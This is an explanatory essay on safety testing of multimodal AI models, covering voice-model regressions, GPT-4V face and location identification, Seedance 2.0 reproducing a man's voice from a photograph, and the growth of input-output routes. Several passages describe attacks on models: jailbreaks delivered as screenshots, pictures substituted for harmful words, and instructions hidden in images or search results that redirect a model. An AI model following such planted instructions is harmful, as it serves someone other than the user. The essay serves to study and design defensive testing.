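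OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, a model for typed conversations, distinguishes tests before release from online measurements, which can show how common a risk is among actual users. The pre-release tests come closer to the worst case and typically use very long conversations containing bad answers from earlier models. OpenAI took early online measurements for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The GPT-Live card says the same monitoring infrastructure covers voice and can measure how common risks are, but it gives no rates.

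### The update to GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live-1.1 to ChatGPT users on 15 October 2026, along with a smaller version called Quip. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the update would understand accents and mixed languages better, make conversation less repetitive and add new voices, including one inspired by grandmothers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* website lists a separate system card for the update.

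The new models did worse than their predecessors on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report. These areas probably correspond to the July categories of sexual content, mental health, emotional reliance and gore. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which relies on an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, calls the declines significant. Neither article gives the scores, so the size of the declines isn't clear.

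Mental health and emotional reliance were already GPT-Live-1's two weakest categories, on both test sets and in both model sizes. In these categories, the right answer also depends most on how the conversation has gone. One possible explanation for the weak results is that a warmer, more natural voice model may encourage people to stay and confide in it, which would make it harder to improve these categories and the conversation together. kv.by reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the causes and improve the results in later releases.

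This is a plan for later and doesn't explain why the company considered the declines acceptable at launch. The company may have judged them small, or expected the live checks around the model to catch the worst answers. Those checks should work better for graphic descriptions than for emotional reliance, which may contain no sentence that a classifier could flag.

How bad a decline looks also depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but better than the August version. GPT-Live-1.1 could also have fallen below GPT-Live-1 while remaining well above Advanced Voice Mode. Users moving from GPT-Live-1, the July model, would then still be getting a less safe model.

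By contrast, Diario TI says the version for outside developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, and describes it as the same model that paying ChatGPT subscribers have used since October. If that is right, the declines may come partly from what surrounds the model in ChatGPT, such as its instructions or the text model that answers harder questions. OpenAI may also have tested the two versions with different prompts. Running the same recordings through both would distinguish between these explanations.

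An update can also make a model more honest in one part of a test and less honest in another, and a single overall honesty score can hide both changes. kv.by reports that OpenAI tested whether the new models admitted their own failures. In programming tasks, GPT-Live-1.1, the larger model, admitted a problem more often than its predecessor, while Quip did slightly worse. When the testers switched off internet access, Quip did better and GPT-Live-1.1 did worse.

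Outsiders could run some of these comparisons. Independent rankings of voice models already exist. Diario TI quotes one from Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-Live-1 combined with GPT-6 Astra scores 83.2, behind Phonic 1 at 87.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9. A similar ranking for safety would need prompts that don't come from one company's failures. The HearSay benchmark does something close to this for privacy, testing every model on the same real recordings. The same approach would work for spoken requests about self-harm or crime, using one set of recordings in clean and noisy versions, with people listening to at least a sample of the answers.

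## Surprises from images and video

Before GPT-4o could speak, OpenAI had extended a text model to images. GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision) accepted images along with a typed request and answered in text. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and made it widely available in September 2023. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (OpenAI, 2023) describes several abilities and faults similar to those that later came with speech.

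### Naming the person in a photograph

GPT-4V first learned to predict the next word in documents containing text and pictures. Web pages often show a politician's photograph next to their name, so a model trained on such pages can learn to name some faces even if nobody builds a face-recognition program. OpenAI tested this ability on celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, whom it used as examples of more private people.

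OpenAI then trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people in pictures or say whether two pictures showed the same person. In internal tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of identification requests, and its rate of correct identifications fell to 0 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures it used, so the model might still identify people correctly in rare cases.

The refusals made the model less useful to blind people. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, began trying GPT-4V with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers in March 2023. By September, the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the people they met and of their own faces. A test that counts refusals would have recorded refusing these requests as a success. OpenAI decided to work on a version for Be My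 Eyes that would describe faces without naming anyone.

GPT-4V also refused questions about age and race, which a photograph can suggest. OpenAI later let GPT-4o give a cautious answer about a speaker's accent, so it was stricter with pictures than with voices. OpenAI called its refusals to draw unsupported conclusions about people conservative and hoped to relax them in low-risk situations.

OpenAI added those refusals in response to problems that outside red teamers found before release. When they asked an early version to choose between several options and explain why, the explanation often contained stereotypes. In another test, a red teamer asked for advice for a woman in a picture, and the model's answer focused on her weight. OpenAI used examples from the red teamers in training, and in the company's internal test the model then refused every request for an unsupported conclusion.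 Such a test works well for direct questions, such as what job someone has. The request for advice is harder to include, because many answers would be acceptable and the problem is what the answer focuses on.

### Finding the place in a photograph

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken. One of its public test sets contained images from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street views. The model generally could not narrow the location further than the city. OpenAI considered this some protection, since the model alone would be unlikely to reveal a person's exact location.

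Location guessing probably came from the same kind of training as face recognition. Captions connect scenes with place names, so a model can predict the captions better if it learns which road markings, plants and shop signs are typical of a place.

The city-level limit reflected one model's ability, not a rule OpenAI had trained it to follow. The refusals that OpenAI describes for pictures of people cover identity, sensitive traits and unsupported conclusions, but not location. A more capable model could therefore locate photographs more precisely without breaking any of these rules. Suppose a city has 500,000 addresses, and a photograph contains three independent clues that each fit one address in 100. Only one address in a million would fit all three by chance, so the search would usually come down to one or two places. A model that reasons step by step can collect such clues, and one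 with web access can look up the candidates.

OpenAI itself found before release that its model could work out where a photograph was taken, but testers need to check for this ability again in every new model. They should use new photographs that have never been online, so that the model can't have memorised them, and remove the coordinates that phones often store in image files. They should also record the distance between each guess and the true location, because a new model might name the right city no more often than its predecessor but locate someone's home far more often.

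### Words inside a picture

A model may treat writing in an image as an instruction. In a typical model that accepts images, one network divides the picture into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. The language model receives these lists and the user's typed words as one sequence. Training teaches it to read text in images, so a printed sentence and a typed one can lead to similar internal states. If the model has learned to follow typed instructions, it may also follow printed ones.

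A model's ability to read text in images is useful when a student photographs a worksheet and asks for help with the second exercise. But nothing in the picture reliably shows which words express the user's wishes and which just happen to be there. Someone could put a forbidden request in an image to avoid a filter that reads only typed text. Or a user might ask for a summary of a screenshot without noticing that it contains a sentence addressed to AI systems. The user is then the victim, because someone else's words influence the answer.

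Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI tested it with screenshots of a large set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It later used a similar method for speech, turning typed prompts into spoken ones with text-to-speech. To protect the released system, OpenAI extracted the text from images and scored it with its existing moderation tools. Together with further training, this brought the refusal rate on a set of screenshots to OpenAI's target of 100 percent.

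Software that extracts text can't help when the picture itself replaces a word. OpenAI therefore created training examples with pictures in place of words, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 chose the two most harmful short phrases in a written request.

2. OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web, such as a knife in place of the word "kill".

3. People checked that the meaning had survived and removed poor examples.

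4. OpenAI combined the results with various system messages to make the training more robust.

When pictures replace some of the words in a request, the request can be harmful even if neither the pictures nor the remaining words are harmful alone. After training with such examples, GPT-4V refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice in an internal evaluation.

A moderation filter is a poor defence against instructions hidden in a user's screenshot. The hidden text might only be an instruction to recommend a certain product, which a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to block. Testers could give the model the same harmless task with and without an unrelated instruction in the picture, and count how often the answer changes.

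Pictures can also influence a model even when they contain no words. When red teamers showed GPT-4V the flags of two states and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. Asking every such question with the images in both orders would catch this. OpenAI expected people to discover many more such weaknesses once the model was widely used.

### A picture generator inside the language model

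ChatGPT's earlier image generator, DALL·E 3, was a separate diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The language model wrote a description, and DALL·E 3 drew it. The description limited the information that reached DALL·E 3, much as the transcript does in a cascaded voice assistant. A description listing ten independent features, each shared by half of humanity, would still fit about 8 million people. The generator could draw someone who matched the description, but it would rarely reproduce the person in a user's photograph.

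In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o that can use everything the model knows. The *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the generator as autoregressive, like GPT-4o's speech. Among the capabilities that bring new risks, it lists transforming one image into another first. It also mentions photorealism, following detailed instructions and reliably including text in pictures.

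OpenAI wanted all of these abilities, so they aren't strictly emergent behaviours, but each has uses nobody specified. Someone can use the same editing tool to change the background of a holiday photograph or to place a colleague at the scene of a crime. Reliable lettering helps people make birthday cards, but also forge receipts. OpenAI described the new risks when it introduced the generator, and could build on safeguards and experience from DALL·E and its video generator, Sora.

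Written prompts alone would miss much of this, because the harm often depends on the photograph. "Put these two people in the same hotel room" is a reasonable request if the photographs show two actors who want a film poster, but it could produce false evidence of an affair if they show a politician and a stranger. Testers therefore need to combine photographs with instructions. Fifty of each make 2,500 pairs, which a classifier can sort before people look at the doubtful ones.

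OpenAI has had to extend its safeguards as its image generator has improved. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's system card for the April 2026 version, describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and make several images from one prompt. A search can bring in text that neither the user nor OpenAI has seen, which could again expose the model to other people's instructions. Testers would have to vary the search results as well as the prompt.

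The September version can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of the details, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. This could make an older test of edited photographs misleading. As a rough model, if a generator preserves 90 percent of a person's likeness in each edit, five edits in a row would leave 59 percent, and the person might no longer be recognisable. A generator that preserves 99 percent each time would leave 95 percent. A test with only one edit would barely distinguish the two generators.

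OpenAI reports that it added safeguards for new risks in both versions. It has since published a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which also covers provenance, or evidence of where an image came from.

### A voice from a photograph of a face

In February 2026, Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, unexpectedly gave a man a voice very close to his own after he uploaded a photograph of his face. Pan Tianhong, founder of the video outlet MediaStorm, described the result in a review published on 9 February, two days after a small public test began. He had provided no recording of his voice and no written prompt. CGTN (2026) quotes him as saying that "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face."

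Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that ByteDance's model used a single photograph to recreate a man's office and a view of him from behind.

Seedance generates pictures and sound at the same time, in two connected branches (TechNode, *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*, 2026). If a person in the video speaks, the model has to generate a voice, and when the user supplies no recording, the face is among the best clues to how that voice should sound.

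There are two plausible explanations for how the model chose Pan's voice. A face gives some indication of age, gender and build, so the model may have chosen a typical voice for a man who looks like him, which happened to be close to his own. Or it may have trained on so many of Pan's videos that it learned to connect his face with his voice.

Pan believes the second explanation. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】字節Seedance2.0爆紅後急停真人素材參考能力，被指無授權下用名人聲樣訓練模型* (2026), he considered it basically certain that ByteDance had used a large number of his company's videos. He said he had given no official permission and received no payment. In NOWnews' *AI能拍電影了！字節跳動推Seedance2.0 影視颶風Tim認：有點恐怖*, he suggested that video platforms' long terms of use may still have allowed it.

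The office is better evidence for memorisation than the voice, because a model can guess something about a man's voice from his face but nothing about the building he works in, unless part of it was visible behind him. The view from behind is weaker evidence, because a model can reasonably guess someone's hair and clothes. Memorisation is still the more likely explanation, but it is unproven. Pan judged the voice by ear, and the news reports don't give a similarity score or the number of videos he generated.

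Moshi's completion of a familiar clip was a related kind of memorisation. For Seedance, the photograph may have served as the opening and the voice as the continuation. Removing repeated clips worked for Moshi but would help less with Seedance, because only the face and voice recur across a presenter's videos.

ByteDance could distinguish between the explanations by testing two groups of volunteers, similar in age and gender, one made up of people who appear in many public videos and the other of people who appear in none. Testers would upload a photograph of each person and use speaker verification to compare the generated voice with the real one. If the model chose voices only by general appearance, the matches should be about equally good in both groups. They should be much better in the first group if it had memorised individuals. Ten 15-second videos of each of 100 people would produce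 just over four hours of sound.

Such a test could have caught the behaviour before anyone outside the company used Seedance. Ordinary test users could easily have missed it, because someone whose voice the model had never learned would hear a plausible stranger's voice and have no reason to complain. If only one user in 10,000 is a presenter whom the model could recognise, a trial with 1,000 random users would probably include none. Pan was an unusually suitable tester because he had published many videos and knew how he sounded in them.

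Whether the reviewer found the behaviour before release depends on what counts as release. Sixth Tone dates the official launch to Thursday 12 February, three days after his review, while CGTN says ByteDance released the model on Monday 9 February, the day of the review. Members of the public had been using it since Saturday 7 February.

### What ByteDance switched off

On the day of Pan's review, ByteDance barred users from supplying realistic photographs or videos of people as references, according to a notice quoted by TechNode. Headlines said ByteDance had suspended a feature that turned faces into voices, but the quoted notice doesn't mention one. The voice was more likely a side effect of a general ability to animate a photograph, and ByteDance blocked the type of input that had revealed it.

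Sing Tao Headline's *Seedance2.0｜AI生成逼真港产片式《龙珠》 真人素材应用煞停* (2026) explains that the web version of Jimeng, ByteDance's creative platform, rejected real faces. Users of the Jimeng and Doubao apps could still create a digital double after recording their own face and voice. The model can then use the recorded voice instead of basing one on the face.

Blocking photographs doesn't remove what the model has learned about a person. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* lists text, images, video and audio as inputs. A realistic drawing of Pan, or a written description that includes his name, might still produce the same voice. ByteDance would need to repeat the voice comparison with these inputs to find out.

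Seedance 2.0's potential audience has grown since February. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance added the model to CapCut, its video editor, which has a reported 736 million monthly mobile users.

### Likeness and voice in Sora 2

OpenAI had limited the same route from the start with Sora 2, its 2025 model for video with sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* lists the use of people's likeness without consent as a risk, and says internal red teamers helped find new challenges before release. OpenAI began with a small number of invited users and restricted uploads of videos and of photorealistic images of people. These limits would have made a discovery like Pan's less likely, whether or not OpenAI had looked for a connection between faces and voices.

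People could still appear in Sora videos through "characters" they made of themselves. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* defines likeness as both appearance and voice, and says that only the person depicted decides who may use their character. Including voice makes sense after Seedance, because someone who agrees to the use of their photograph may not expect to hear their own voice in the video.

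OpenAI later relaxed its upload rule to let users submit a photograph of another person if they declared that the person had consented, although the resulting videos were subject to stricter limits than those made with characters. Like the ticked box at some voice-cloning companies, this declaration does not prove consent. The change also made the Seedance test relevant to Sora. OpenAI could have uploaded photographs of willing public figures and checked whose voices the resulting videos used.

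OpenAI put visible and invisible marks on Sora's videos and kept internal tools that could trace a video from its pictures or sound, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

### Why pairs of modalities need testing together

Seedance produced both the face and the voice of a real person, Pan, when the user had supplied only one of them. Separate tests of its pictures and sound could have missed this problem, because the face could have looked acceptable and the voice could have sounded clear and natural.

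A model with *m* kinds of input and *n* kinds of output has *m* × *n* routes from input to output. OpenAI built GPT-4o to accept text, audio, images and video, and to produce text, audio and images, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 routes. The table gives an example for some of these routes, drawn from several models. A dash marks a route with no example among the cases discussed so far.

| Input | Text output | Audio output | Image output |
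|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Complying with a forbidden request | Speaking with an unexpected accent | Drawing a forged document |
| Audio | Naming a speaker | Answering in the user's voice | – |
| Image | Naming a face or a city | Giving a face its real voice | Altering a photograph of a real person |
| Video | – | – | – |

The number of routes from input to output grows faster than the number of modalities. If a model has *m* input and *n* output modalities, adding one modality as both input and output creates (*m* + 1)(*n* + 1) − *mn* = *m* + *n* + 1 new routes. A text model has one route. Adding speech brings the total to four, and adding images as well brings it to nine. The old tests directly cover only the text-to-text route.

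Users can also combine inputs. Four kinds of input give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations, or 45 routes to three kinds of output. If the model can also combine outputs, there are seven possible sets of outputs and 105 routes. These combinations matter because a request could look harmless until the model put the text and picture together, as in the GPT-4V training examples that replaced words with pictures.

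Seedance accepts up to nine images, three videos and three audio files, with a maximum of 12 files in total. That allows 149 combinations of file numbers and types, without counting differences in the files' content or order. Nobody can test every combination thoroughly, so developers have to choose which ones to focus on.

The training data can guide that choice. Faces often appear there with names and voices, and street scenes with their locations. Testers could give the model one half of such a pair and check whether it supplies the other half without being told. They need to know the correct answers and keep them from the model. In 2023, OpenAI showed GPT-4V pictures of its employees, whose names it knew. The same pictures could test a video generator if testers also had recordings of the employees' voices to compare with its output. But a model might pass this test because those employees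 weren't in its training data, and still recognise Pan, so the volunteers would also have to include people with hundreds of videos online.
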